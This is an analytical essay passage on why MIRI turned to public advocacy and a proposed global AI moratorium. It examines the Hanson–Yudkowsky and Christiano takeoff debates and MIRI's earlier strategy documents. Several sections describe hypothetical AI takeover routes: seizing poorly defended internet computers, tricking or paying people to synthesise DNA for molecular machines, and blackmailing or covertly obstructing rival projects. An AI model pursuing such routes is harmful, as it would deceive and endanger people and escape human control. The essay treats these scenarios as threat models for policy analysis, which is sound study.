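# MIRI's 2023 turn to public communication and an international AI moratorium

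## MIRI, takeoff speed and the competing explanations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger that AI smarter than people would pose to humanity. For its first two decades, it worked mainly on technical questions and spoke mainly to technical people. In 2023 it began asking governments and the public for a moratorium, meaning an indefinite worldwide halt to the development of more capable general AI. At the end of the following year, MIRI (2024) wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend research on the most advanced systems.

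Other people worried about AI also shifted in these years from technical research towards law, government and public opinion. The reason is not obvious. They may have come to expect AI to improve gradually, giving governments time to see the danger and respond. They may have lost hope in a technical solution and thought little time remained. Or officials and the public may have been readier to listen than expected. MIRI is a good test of the first explanation, because its co-founder and best-known thinker had argued since at least 2008 that the decisive advance would be sudden.

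### From speeding AI up to making it safe

That co-founder is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who set up the organisation, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. The founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky examined that assumption and decided it was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend.

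A single date makes the change look sharper than it was. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax filings from 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and a first version of its document *Creating Friendly AI* came out in April 2001. So the founders were thinking about the machine's motives almost from the start. The change was that Yudkowsky stopped believing intelligence would automatically bring good motives.

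From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI put most of its effort into building communities interested in catastrophic risk and clear reasoning. From 2013 it worked on the mathematical foundations of reasoning agents, and from 2017 to 2020 it pursued a more engineering-heavy programme of alignment research. Governments were not its main audience in any of these periods.

### Speed, date and the number of builders

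"Takeoff" is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. The research group AI Impacts describes it more loosely as AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. According to the group, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Later writers mostly dropped the moderate category and changed the durations. Here, a fast takeoff means one that lasts days to months and leaves institutions little or no time to react once it starts. A gradual takeoff, which many writers still call slow, takes years and has large visible effects before AI becomes overwhelming.

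People often confuse the speed of a takeoff with its date. Estimates of the date are called timelines, and a person can combine any timeline with any speed. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), for example, Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering, thought a gradual takeoff more likely and put the chance of human-level AI within about 300 years at roughly 75 per cent. Somebody else might expect a gradual takeoff to begin next year, or a sudden one in 2090. Yudkowsky has pointed out one connection between speed and date. If takeoff is gradual, AI must start to have large effects well before superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task) is within reach, so people who expect a gradual takeoff should expect big changes sooner, relative to that endpoint, than people who expect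 a fast one.

Takeoff scenarios also differ in who brings the takeoff about. A single small project might do it in secret, or an industry of large firms might do it in public. This question is separate from speed, although a sudden takeoff suggests a lone project and a gradual one suggests an industry. A small team could work in secret for years, and a large public company could have a sudden breakthrough. A government can regulate a firm it knows about even if time is short, but a slow takeoff doesn't help it act on a project it has never heard of.

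### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In November and December 2008 Yudkowsky debated this with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of posts on their shared blog. MIRI later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky argued that AI would at some point undergo a "fast, local increase in capability", which he nicknamed "foom". He meant that the increase would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and that it would happen inside one system, which would leave everyone else behind.

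His main reason was feedback. Natural selection built the human brain, and the brain then stayed roughly constant while people used it to accumulate knowledge. An AI that can redesign its own methods of thinking is in a different position, because its output goes back into the thing that produces the output. Yudkowsky compared this with a bond. An investor who spends the interest every year has received a total of y = m·t after t years, which is a straight line. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest gets growth in proportion to what is already there:

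dy/dt = m·y, with the solution y = e^(m·t).

Yudkowsky reasoned that since human knowledge already grows roughly exponentially with an unchanging brain, growth should become faster than exponential if improving the brain itself became part of the process. He did not think anyone could calculate the path, but he predicted that such a feedback loop would either die out, because each improvement yielded too little further improvement, or keep accelerating. A smooth, gentle rise would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, and he saw no reason to expect that.

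He had other arguments that do not depend on self-improvement. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate our size, which suggested to him that evolution met no steep diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. Processors of the time ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. An AI that was improving itself slowly might also multiply its hardware thousands of times within minutes by seizing badly defended computers on the internet or renting more.

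On locality, Yudkowsky observed that AI programs with different designs could hardly share what they had learned, let alone improvements to their code, so whatever a system gained by rewriting itself would stay with that system.

The part of the case most relevant to governments is an analogy with nuclear fission. If each neutron in a pile of uranium leads on average to 0.9994 further neutrons, the reaction dies away. At 1.0006 it grows, and under the wrong conditions it can double in a tenth of a second. "You can't count on warning, or time to react," Yudkowsky wrote. The remedy he had in mind was also technical. A team with enough insight would build an AI whose values would survive however many times it modified itself.

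Hanson disputed both the speed and the locality. As he understood the scenario, one AI would grow within about a week from unimportance to being strong enough to take over the world, an increase he put at more than twenty orders of magnitude. He said hardly any AI researcher or growth economist would estimate anything like it. A model with only two factors that speed each other up can produce infinite growth, he argued, but dozens of factors interact in real economies, and the result is usually steady exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. Against locality, he cited Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the first computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s, and whose stated plan was to make tools that would help the team make better tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands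 of small insights from a large community. The blogger Scott Alexander, in his later account of these disputes, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, writes that Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had the timetable wrong. He expected it to take "some number of years" to push an AI up to the critical point, with the explosion only after that. A person who expects a fast takeoff can also expect years of ordinary, visible, commercially useful progress beforehand, so the arrival of impressive but controllable AI products does not show that such a person was mistaken.

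On 11 December Yudkowsky added that his argument did not need a one-week takeoff and would work just as well with a two-year one. Hanson answered that if the world could see the AI after one year, it might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that the takeoff would still be local, and that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Neither man was talking about regulation, but the same condition applies to it. A gradual takeoff would give a government more time to act only if the builders could not keep the project secret.

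### Christiano's measure of a gradual takeoff

Ten years later, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the gradual view its standard formulation in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. If a slightly worse version of an incredibly capable AI already transforms the economy and the balance of military power, the transformation begins before the incredibly capable AI exists.

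To make the claim testable, Christiano defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, against roughly 3 per cent in recent decades, so even the "slow" scenario is extremely fast by historical standards. In a shorter post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he located the disagreement in the period before powerful AI arrives. He thinks weaker systems will already have changed the world radically by then, and people who expect a fast takeoff do not.

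Yudkowsky still disagreed in the early 2020s. In September 2021 he and Christiano tried to settle the question in a written conversation. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes Christiano as arguing that investment and ability would increase continuously, and that the world would already look strange when general AI arrived, while Yudkowsky argued for a phase change. Yudkowsky also objected that Christiano's premise could be true without being reassuring. For example, an almost-critical nuclear pile did exist before the first critical one in Chicago, but only an hour before.

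Even if Christiano is right, there may be less warning than "four years" suggests. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case in which AI can replace human labour perfectly and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a single year when AI output rises from 100 to 300 per cent of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grows from almost nothing to match human output, and with ordinary human growth the economy slightly more than doubles. This takeoff only just counts as slow by Christiano's measure. But AI output is only around 1 per cent of human output at the start of those four years, 4 per cent a year later and 11 per cent a year after that, so national accounts would show little unusual for the first two years.

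Some critics reject economic output as a measure because people might lose control of AI before growth speeds up. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy published a report that instead uses AI's capabilities, measuring the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. But politicians can respond to AI that people already use, and laboratory capabilities may not show up in it. Under either measure, the political question is how much of the change outsiders would notice, and how early.

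### Three explanations of the turn to governments

The takeoff explanation holds that people worried about AI turned to governments because they came to expect a gradual takeoff. Its supporters have a good argument. Legislatures need years to pass a law and more years to enforce it. If AI goes from useful to overwhelming in a few weeks, no law drafted after the start can matter, and only the people who write the program have any influence. If the transition takes years, weaker systems will displace workers, help criminals and malfunction in public while they are still too weak to do irreparable damage. One of those malfunctions may be a warning shot, a serious but survivable incident that persuades a government to act after arguments have failed. Voters will have seen the effects at work and at home, and the companies responsible will be large and easy to find. Anyone who stops expecting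 a sudden takeoff and starts expecting a gradual one therefore has a new reason to care about governments.

The premise of this argument appeared in print long before 2023. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik argued that if a few developers of a "seed AI", a first program that then improves itself, will control the outcome, altruists should concentrate on those developers or on the military and corporate leaders above them. If society as a whole will shape AI, then governance, social dynamics and people without technical training become important. Tomasik was giving advice, however, and did not claim that anybody had changed jobs because of it. He also suspected that the practical question was who would control the result, rather than how long a takeoff would last.

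I don't think believing in a gradual takeoff automatically leads to government work, and many who hold that belief would agree, because it also supports continuing technical research. A long takeoff gives researchers years to experiment on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. It may also make campaigners less necessary. Tomasik expected society to "pick up the slack" as AI became more prominent. The takeoff explanation works only if a gradual takeoff helps political work more than it helps research, and it is hard to say in general whether it does.

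The pessimism explanation, which doesn't involve takeoff, is that people turned to governments because they lost hope in technical solutions and thought little time was left. If alignment research is advancing far too slowly and companies will build superintelligence soon unless someone stops them, better research can't solve the problem in time. A company that stops alone merely hands the lead to a competitor, and a country that stops alone may do the same, so only governments acting together can stop everyone. MIRI's own stated reasons include a judgement of this kind. But while pessimism gives people a reason to want a halt, it doesn't explain why they would expect asking for one to do any good. A pessimist could equally keep looking for an unlikely technical breakthrough or give up, so the explanation also needs a reason why politics looked better than those alternatives.

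According to the receptivity explanation, the change was that the public and officials proved readier to listen than expected. Someone may have wanted a halt for years but kept quiet because a politician would have laughed, or because the proposal lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can discuss in public without being dismissed. Once the reaction changes, the proposal becomes worth making. Public interest in AI also need not follow the technology closely. In an update of February 2015, Tomasik recorded that a wave of publicity had followed Bostrom's book and remarks by Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, far sooner than he had imagined. MIRI still went on with technical research, so press attention alone cannot have been enough to change its strategy. A supporter of the receptivity explanation would reasonably answer that press attention does not mean officials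 are willing to listen.

The explanations lead to different expectations about what the record should contain.

| Explanation | Which belief changes | When the turn comes | What people then ask of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | The expected takeoff lengthens from weeks or months to years | After the change of view about takeoff, perhaps before the public takes any interest | Rules that tighten as AI improves, and preparations to act on warning shots |
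| Pessimism | Hope of solving alignment in time falls, or the expected date moves closer | After disappointing research or surprising progress in AI, whatever the public mood | A halt before dangerous systems exist |
| Receptivity | The expected reaction of officials and the public improves | Soon after a visible change in that reaction | Whatever the group already wanted and had thought hopeless to request |

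A demand for a halt fits pessimism best, but someone who expects a gradual takeoff and fears the outcome may also want one. The last column is more useful for understanding the timing of action. If nobody can count on warning once a takeoff begins, governments must act beforehand rather than wait for evidence. Belief in a fast takeoff can therefore be a reason to approach governments, provided one thinks they might act on an argument alone.

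The explanations are also compatible. Pessimism could have given MIRI a motive to go public, while receptivity gave it the opportunity. Receptivity and takeoff are harder to separate, because a successful AI product can draw public attention and also look like a stage in a gradual takeoff. But the takeoff explanation is a claim about what people believed, not about how AI developed. A defender of it could well be right that AI advanced by visible steps, that these alarmed the public, and that the alarm drew people like Yudkowsky into politics. Yudkowsky could still have noticed that senators had become interested in AI without changing his mind about how the last stage would go.

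### What one case can prove

The strong form of the takeoff explanation is that nobody would have turned to governments without believing in a gradual takeoff. If MIRI turned to governments while its leaders still expected a fast takeoff, that one counterexample is enough to refute it.

The posts of 2008 and the conversation of 2021 are not enough to establish the counterexample, because MIRI's leaders may have changed their minds since. They could have moved part of the way, from expecting a takeoff of weeks to one of a year or two, without announcing it. Silence about takeoff in a later document would not settle the matter either, since an author writing for a senator may leave out a technical dispute that he still cares about. The structure of the proposals is better evidence. A plan that requires governments to stop development before a takeoff starts does not depend on the takeoff being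 gradual, as a plan for them to watch it unfold and step in halfway would.

The weaker form of the explanation would still hold. Belief in a gradual takeoff may have moved many other people, or made the turn easier for those who had further reasons, and we can learn little from a single organisation about how common that was. MIRI is also unusual, because its founder had defended an extreme position on takeoff in public for fifteen years and its staff were gloomier about alignment than most of their colleagues. This makes its turn hard to explain for anyone who thinks belief in a gradual takeoff was necessary, but it also makes MIRI unrepresentative of people who worry about AI.

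## Why MIRI kept away from governments before 2020

In 2008, long before MIRI took any political action against dangerous AI, Yudkowsky explained why he preferred a technical project to a political one. Some of his reasons assume a fast takeoff, so he would have had to drop them if he had come to expect a gradual one. Others concern the cost and difficulty of politics, and would hold at any speed. If MIRI kept away from governments because it expected a fast takeoff, the reasons that depend on speed should have been decisive.

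He gave them in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's academic collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The chapter later appeared among the core readings of *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of posts on AI strategy.

### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky sorted ways of reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy requires only enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a specific task. A majoritarian strategy requires most of a large existing group to act in a particular way, such as most of a legislature, a country's voters or the countries in the United Nations. A unanimous strategy requires everybody to cooperate, because one defector or a small group can defeat it catastrophically. He considered unanimous strategies unworkable but noted that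 people still propose them.

The kind that suits AI depends on what a single AI can do. Yudkowsky considers four scenarios. He calls an AI "Friendly" if its motives are benevolent and stay that way as it improves itself.

| Scenario | What an unfriendly AI can do | What Friendly AIs can do |
|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | The first powerful AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself | A majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones |
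| Easy local | The first powerful AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself | One Friendly AI, together with human institutions, can fend off any number of unfriendly ones |
| Difficult local | The first AI past some threshold can wipe out humanity | The first AI past the same threshold can prevent a hostile AI from arising or doing harm |
| Unanimous | One AI can destroy humanity despite the efforts of Friendly AIs | No AI can stop people from building one AI after another |

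Ordinary legislation makes sense in the majoritarian scenario. Most researchers don't want to build a dangerous AI, so once somebody knows how to build a safe one, the others will copy the method. A legislature could require researchers to report their safety strategies publicly, or penalise those whose AIs cause damage. Some people would still make mistakes, but the Friendly majority of AIs would contain the harm. Yudkowsky compares this to the world before nuclear and biological weapons, in which a criminal could do damage but not on a global scale.

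He thought a scenario that required unanimous cooperation was hopeless because someone would eventually not cooperate, just as dealing cards from a deck one after another will eventually turn up the ace of clubs. But he thought a balance of abilities that would require unanimity was unlikely.

### The first mover and the lone defector

Yudkowsky concentrated on the difficult local scenario because he thought sharp jumps in intelligence "constitute the dominant probability". Besides the self-improvement and seized hardware he discussed with Hanson, he had two reasons to expect such jumps. First, the distance from a stupid person to Einstein looks enormous to us but is tiny on the scale of possible minds, so an AI might cross it quickly. Second, our ancestors became much more effective in a short time, even though the pressure of natural selection on their genes was roughly steady.

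He inferred from a jump of this kind what he calls a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on the character of whichever mind first passes some threshold. He describes three ways this could happen. An AI might pass the critical point of self-improvement and reach superintelligence within weeks, while every other project is still far behind. Two projects might instead be almost level, with one AI solving protein folding three days before the other and acquiring nanotechnology six hours before it, a long enough lead to disable the other's research. Or the first AI to take over the computers on the internet might keep them from later AIs, then hold back rival projects through economic domination, blackmail or covert action.

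An AI might turn its intelligence into physical power within days. If it thought a million times faster than a person, it could work out how proteins fold and email DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise them to order. It could then pay somebody to mix the vials that arrive by courier, or trick them into it. This would produce crude molecular machines, which the AI could use to build better ones. Yudkowsky admitted that the scenario was only something he had thought of, but he guessed that it would take about a week, too little time for any parliament to do anything useful.

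The first-mover effect depends less on speed than this example suggests. According to Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2008), some of Yudkowsky's claims about how fast an AI could take over the world were implausible, but his argument required only an important first-mover advantage, which depends weakly on speed. That seems right up to a point, because a leader that nobody can dislodge wins even if it takes years. But a longer takeoff also gives outsiders time to intervene if they can see it, as Hanson pointed out in 2008. Hanson also rejected the first-mover claim itself, and argued against it at a private event described in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011).

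If the claim is true, one project must build a Friendly AI on its first attempt, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. This is an extremely hard technical problem, but a single group could in principle solve it. Regulation would not be enough. A law that made 99 out of 100 developers careful would be a great success by the usual standards, but it would fail if the remaining developer could cause a global catastrophe. Yudkowsky adds that politicians cannot change what a lone defector is able to do, any more than they can change the speed of light.

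That last step has a gap, because a legislature that can't decide what a rogue AI would be capable of may still be able to decide who gets the means to build one. Laws can't make a nuclear bomb harmless either, but few people can build one because the materials are scarce and governments watch them. Whether AI can be restricted in the same way depends on what it takes to build it, which is a separate question from how fast it improves afterwards.

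### A provision for switching

Yudkowsky did not treat his strategy as final. He writes that if intelligence turned out not to jump sharply, people could switch to trying to make most AIs Friendly instead of just the first. He thought it was safer to prepare for the jump, because an AI designed to stay Friendly under extreme conditions should also stay Friendly under milder ones. Preparations made only for slow-growing AI would not carry over if a first mover appeared.

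This passage is probably the best evidence for the takeoff explanation in Yudkowsky's early work. In it, he explicitly bases his choice between a technical project and a broader strategy on whether intelligence jumps. Based on the chapter, we would expect him to start working on laws and standards for the whole industry if he had later come to believe that takeoff would be gradual.

But the provision does not fit a moratorium very well. Under the strategy he would switch to, people go on building AI and most of them build it safely. Later in the chapter he writes that speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy and slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy, while halting one "tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy". So even if Yudkowsky had been persuaded of a gradual takeoff in 2008, he would have needed some further reason to ask for a worldwide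 halt.

The provision also doesn't account for how long a political campaign takes. Yudkowsky says elsewhere in the chapter that a majoritarian strategy needs decades, so someone who waits until it is clear that no sharp jump is coming may be too late to build a movement. The bridge comparison works for engineering, because a careful design remains useful whichever scenario turns out to be true, but years of research on Friendly AI would not have given MIRI any allies in a legislature.

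### Reasons that would survive a gradual takeoff

Yudkowsky's account of majoritarian strategies focuses mostly on their difficulty. Their advocates have to build a movement from nothing, make it a recognised force in public policy and then defeat the opposing factions. Success depends partly on luck, events they can't control and "the public's prior willingness to hear". History books make the odds look better than they are because they describe the movements that achieved something and omit the far larger number that didn't. He advised people not to attempt such a campaign unless they were willing to devote their whole lives to it, and warned that one life would not be enough.

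A hundred million dollars is hard to raise, he says, but vastly easier to obtain than a global political change. His argument doesn't depend on takeoff speed. If the public is unwilling to listen, a campaign is a bad investment whether AI will take a week or ten years to become overwhelming. The condition he states is the public's willingness to listen. A gradual takeoff might increase that willingness by giving people something to see, but so might anything else that caught their attention.

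His doubts about a halt didn't depend on speed either. He thought more computing power was harmful on balance, because it lets less sophisticated people build AI and doesn't help anyone make it Friendly. He joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. A ban would therefore have to restrain more and more people over time.

He called not building hostile AI in the first place "excellent advice", but objected that nobody could make everyone follow it. He also saw a danger in going without superintelligence for good. Humanity had survived the nuclear age with some close calls, and he doubted that human institutions could keep every such risk near zero for long. In 2008 he hoped for a technical solution, a Friendly AI, despite the political difficulties. The pessimism explanation is about what happens when that hope disappears.

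Two years later, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argued more directly against a treaty in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They considered a proposal, associated with Sun co-founder Bill Joy, to regulate and restrict dangerous technologies globally. They answered that AI might also help to eradicate diseases and avert nuclear risks, and that these benefits, along with the competitive advantage for whoever had the AI, would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce. They gave this as the reason the institute mainly promoted Friendly AI.

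According to the same paper, the first AI with humanlike research ability might reach superintelligence faster than "researchers and policy-makers can develop adequate safety measures". If the takeoff is fast, both groups have to finish their work before it starts. Speed is therefore a reason to start early, but not by itself a reason to favour research over policy. That preference also requires the belief that research can succeed in advance and politics can't.

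Yudkowsky and colleagues also suspected that AI was primarily a software problem, which would be solved by a new insight rather than by more hardware. This bears on the gap in the argument about defectors, because anyone with a computer might have such an insight, and inspectors couldn't find it the way they can find a factory. MIRI later came to think a halt was enforceable, partly because the most advanced AI had turned out to need large numbers of specialised chips. That change didn't require MIRI to revise its view of takeoff.

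The 2010 paper lists international cooperation among the topics that deserved research, along with ways of avoiding an arms race in which the winner is whoever sacrifices the most safety for speed. The institute was willing to study what states might do, but it didn't see persuading them as its job.

### What MIRI's leaders expected of officials in 2013

By 2013 Luke Muehlhauser was MIRI's executive director, and he was less certain than Yudkowsky about how the future would go. In a post that year, *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, he gave reasons to worry about powerful decision-makers. He wrote that otherwise intelligent people said unreasonable things about AI safety, that elites had handled the 2008 financial crisis and climate change badly, and that AI might arrive suddenly. He also described a hopeful argument, which he did not endorse, that elites would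 probably take precautions if visible signs preceded AI, as they had against asteroids. According to this argument, there would probably be such signs because progress in fields such as computer vision and speech recognition had mostly been smooth. This closely resembles the reasoning behind the takeoff explanation, and Muehlhauser had set it out ten years before MIRI went to the public. A companion project in 2013 looked for lessons in how policymakers had dealt with earlier threats.

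In October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met three people who had doubts about MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the start of his career; and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist and now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky began by saying that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, that he did not expect this to change, and that MIRI's mission was therefore to "just go do it".

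He then said he would be "much more optimistic of our civilization handling it well" if he expected a series of AI disasters of gradually increasing size, which people could plot on neat charts leading up to one caused by superintelligence. He did not expect this, because he thought the problems that matter only appear after an AI has begun to improve itself explosively. By his own account, then, he despaired of governments partly because he expected a fast takeoff.

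The same belief made Yudkowsky less willing to leave the problem to companies. Steinhardt thought businesses would have a strong incentive to get an AI's goals right long before it became superhuman, since customers want products that do what they ask. Yudkowsky agreed that he would leave more of the problem to commercial AI if there were a gradual commercial path to a solution. But he expected commercial systems to remain well below human levels of abstraction until a sudden jump. When Steinhardt could not name anyone working on the problem, Yudkowsky said he believed the same would be true in thirty years.

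Later the conversation turned to politicians, with little mention of takeoff. Yudkowsky recalled that the physicist Leo Szilard's concern about nuclear chain reactions had reached President Roosevelt in a letter from Albert Einstein. Roosevelt paid attention, but Yudkowsky did not think a president would now. Karnofsky replied that people had taken even far-fetched worries about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, seriously. Amodei said the geneticist George Church had written to President Obama and got a hundred million dollars, though Amodei conceded when pressed that it had taken more than one letter. Karnofsky thought it was not that hard to find powerful supporters once you could say that a technology had military or national-security implications.

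Yudkowsky could imagine well-known AI researchers getting money from politicians by promising to hold off terrorists, but he was less sure that anybody could explain Friendly AI to politicians. He ranked dangers from easiest to hardest to understand as asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought governments could understand the first three, although they did not know how dangerous engineered viruses were or which parts of biotechnology to worry about. He thought nanotechnology was too hard for them to understand and AI was "just beyond them". Amodei disagreed, at least about biotechnology, and said that DARPA, the American military's research agency, had at one time declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns.

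As far as the transcript shows, none of the participants had tested these claims by talking to a legislator about superintelligence. They argued from examples that don't settle much. Asteroids are easy to picture, and protecting against them offends no industry. The collider worries got attention, but attention is easy to get. Yudkowsky's ranking is still useful evidence of what he believed. He thought officials would fail to understand the danger even if someone explained it years ahead, and a gradual takeoff would have removed that obstacle only if it also made the danger easier to understand.

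Someone who expects a fast takeoff can still try to persuade a government beforehand, but Yudkowsky ruled this out because he had a low opinion of governments. A change in either belief could therefore have turned him to politics. He could have come to expect gradually increasing disasters and hoped that governments would learn from them, or he could have kept his view of takeoff but decided that officials could follow the argument, and asked them to act before any disaster.

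Karnofsky wanted MIRI to do something in between. He thought the problem was far too hard for Yudkowsky and a team Yudkowsky had trained, and wanted it to become a large academic field like string theory. He argued that when people recognise a technology as dangerous, they sometimes agree to hold back, and the government often takes control of it. Yudkowsky said he would be much more enthusiastic if he could picture everybody knowing how to build a Friendly AI without somebody learning how to build an unfriendly one five years earlier. The Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, had already tried to engage academics. Yudkowsky thought this hadn't worked, which also influenced him.

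At one point Muehlhauser raised a worldwide halt as a hypothetical. Yudkowsky had said that a question-answering AI with no goals of its own might be possible, but would take fifty years longer to develop than a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser remarked that many approaches would be open "if we get to convince the whole world to stop building AI". Nobody pursued the idea, and they all seem to have taken his remark to mean that the slower designs were out of reach.

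MIRI moved from strategy research to technical research at the beginning of 2013. Muehlhauser thought technical problems attracted the cleverest people, who might then think about strategy as well, and that academics took such problems more seriously. He also expected some strategic questions to become answerable only through technical work. These reasons had little to do with takeoff or politics. By then, other organisations, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had taken over much of the strategy research and community-building. MIRI may have kept away from governments partly because it was a small organisation and picked work that it thought it could do and that others weren't doing.

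### The missing fire alarm and private research

In the 2013 conversation, Amodei had theorized that there would come a moment when people agreed that AI was imminent and began to take the problem seriously. Yudkowsky was unwilling to count on it, and in October 2017 he explained why in an essay on MIRI's website, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*.

The essay begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke about 75 per cent of the time. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the student reacted only 10 per cent of the time. People look at each other to find out whether there is an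 emergency, and everybody sees everybody else looking calm. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm not only tells people about a fire, which they may already suspect, but also lets each person know that the others know, so nobody risks embarrassment by getting up.

He argued that no event would do this for AI. Experts cannot be relied on to give warning, since even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. Enrico Fermi gave 90 per cent odds against a chain reaction in uranium three years before he supervised one. Many impressive new AI systems might appear, and people would still disagree about whether they were warning signs.

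The argument concerns timelines and social behaviour more than takeoff. It would apply to a gradual takeoff too, because people could see warning signs for years while each waited for someone else to act. It therefore counts against the hopeful case that Muehlhauser had described, in which visible signs lead to precautions. But the evidence for it is thin. Yudkowsky chose the cases of Wright and Fermi because the experts were wrong, and the behaviour of eight groups of students is weak evidence of how a whole society responds to a technology over years. A single event could also refute his prediction that no event will ever make concern about AI respectable, which would give him a reason to speak to the public that he had thought he would never get.

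Yudkowsky addressed the essay mainly to people who thought it was too early to work on alignment. He advised them to stop waiting for general agreement and start the work. He could have concluded from the same premise that governments must act before there is a consensus, but he did not expect them to.

MIRI became even more private in November 2018, when Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that it would keep most new results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. He worried that some of the work would help others build more powerful AI sooner. He also wanted researchers to be able to follow an idea without asking at every step whether it would be safe to publish.

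This worry dated back to at least 2013, when Muehlhauser said that much of the disagreement about academia was really about whether the problem could be tackled in public, since someone could use knowledge of Friendly AI to build AI of any kind. Yudkowsky estimated that specifying the goals was only about a tenth of the work, and the rest was building an AI to an unusually rigorous standard. On that estimate, most of what a successful Friendly AI project learned would also be useful to a careless competitor.

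Private research suits a local strategy, in which one team has to solve the problem before anyone else builds something worse. It is awkward for a majoritarian strategy, because officials and voters reasonably want to see an organisation's findings before they follow its advice. But Soares's rule was about research results, so MIRI could have followed it and still warned the public, much as companies lobby governments without revealing trade secrets. The decision to keep results private shows that MIRI still hoped to make technical progress worth protecting. The research programme had started in 2017, and its failure by 2020 removed much of that hope.

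## Deeper pessimism without a public campaign, 2020 to 2022

In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They had been looking for a way to build AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the process of many small automatic adjustments that produces today's neural networks. Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the plan badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was wrong. He stopped partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon he thought general AI might arrive.

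By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders already had both motives that the pessimism explanation requires. Their research had disappointed them, and they thought time was short. They were also pessimistic about most other people's proposals. Yet every option they listed was a form of research: housing several approaches at once, committing to a new one after a period of exploration, or reusing parts of the old theory. MIRI could have afforded a few lobbyists, since it had received more than $6 million that year and didn't hold a winter fundraiser. The update mentions bad government only as a reason to leave the Bay Area, where MIRI's staff were unhappy about the housing crisis.

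### Yudkowsky's case against frightening the public

In early September 2021, in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky told a group of anonymous invitees that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He advised them to prepare for a "miracle", by which he meant that part of his understanding of the problem might turn out to be wrong in a way that helped.

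One of them asked whether the difficulty was mainly technical or social, and Yudkowsky said it was technical. Even if a handful of projects or major governments cooperated, he said, somebody else would build general AI three months or two years later, unless the governments were willing to start nuclear wars over it. The cooperating projects could only stop the others with a powerful AI of their own, and they wouldn't be able to align one in time. The questioner objected that this sounded like a coordination problem, since humanity could in principle agree not to build it. Yudkowsky answered that he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but "Earth was never going to go down that route".

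Another participant asked whether it was hopeless to stir up so much public fear that all such research became difficult. Yudkowsky didn't want to dismiss the idea entirely, but he said a delay of three months or two years would be worthless if everybody died at the end of it. If a technical breakthrough came, he added, a frightened public might obstruct the project that could use it. Officials might also use the fear to argue for building general AI first, so that the right country had it. He thought a government project would be "much more hopeless" than DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

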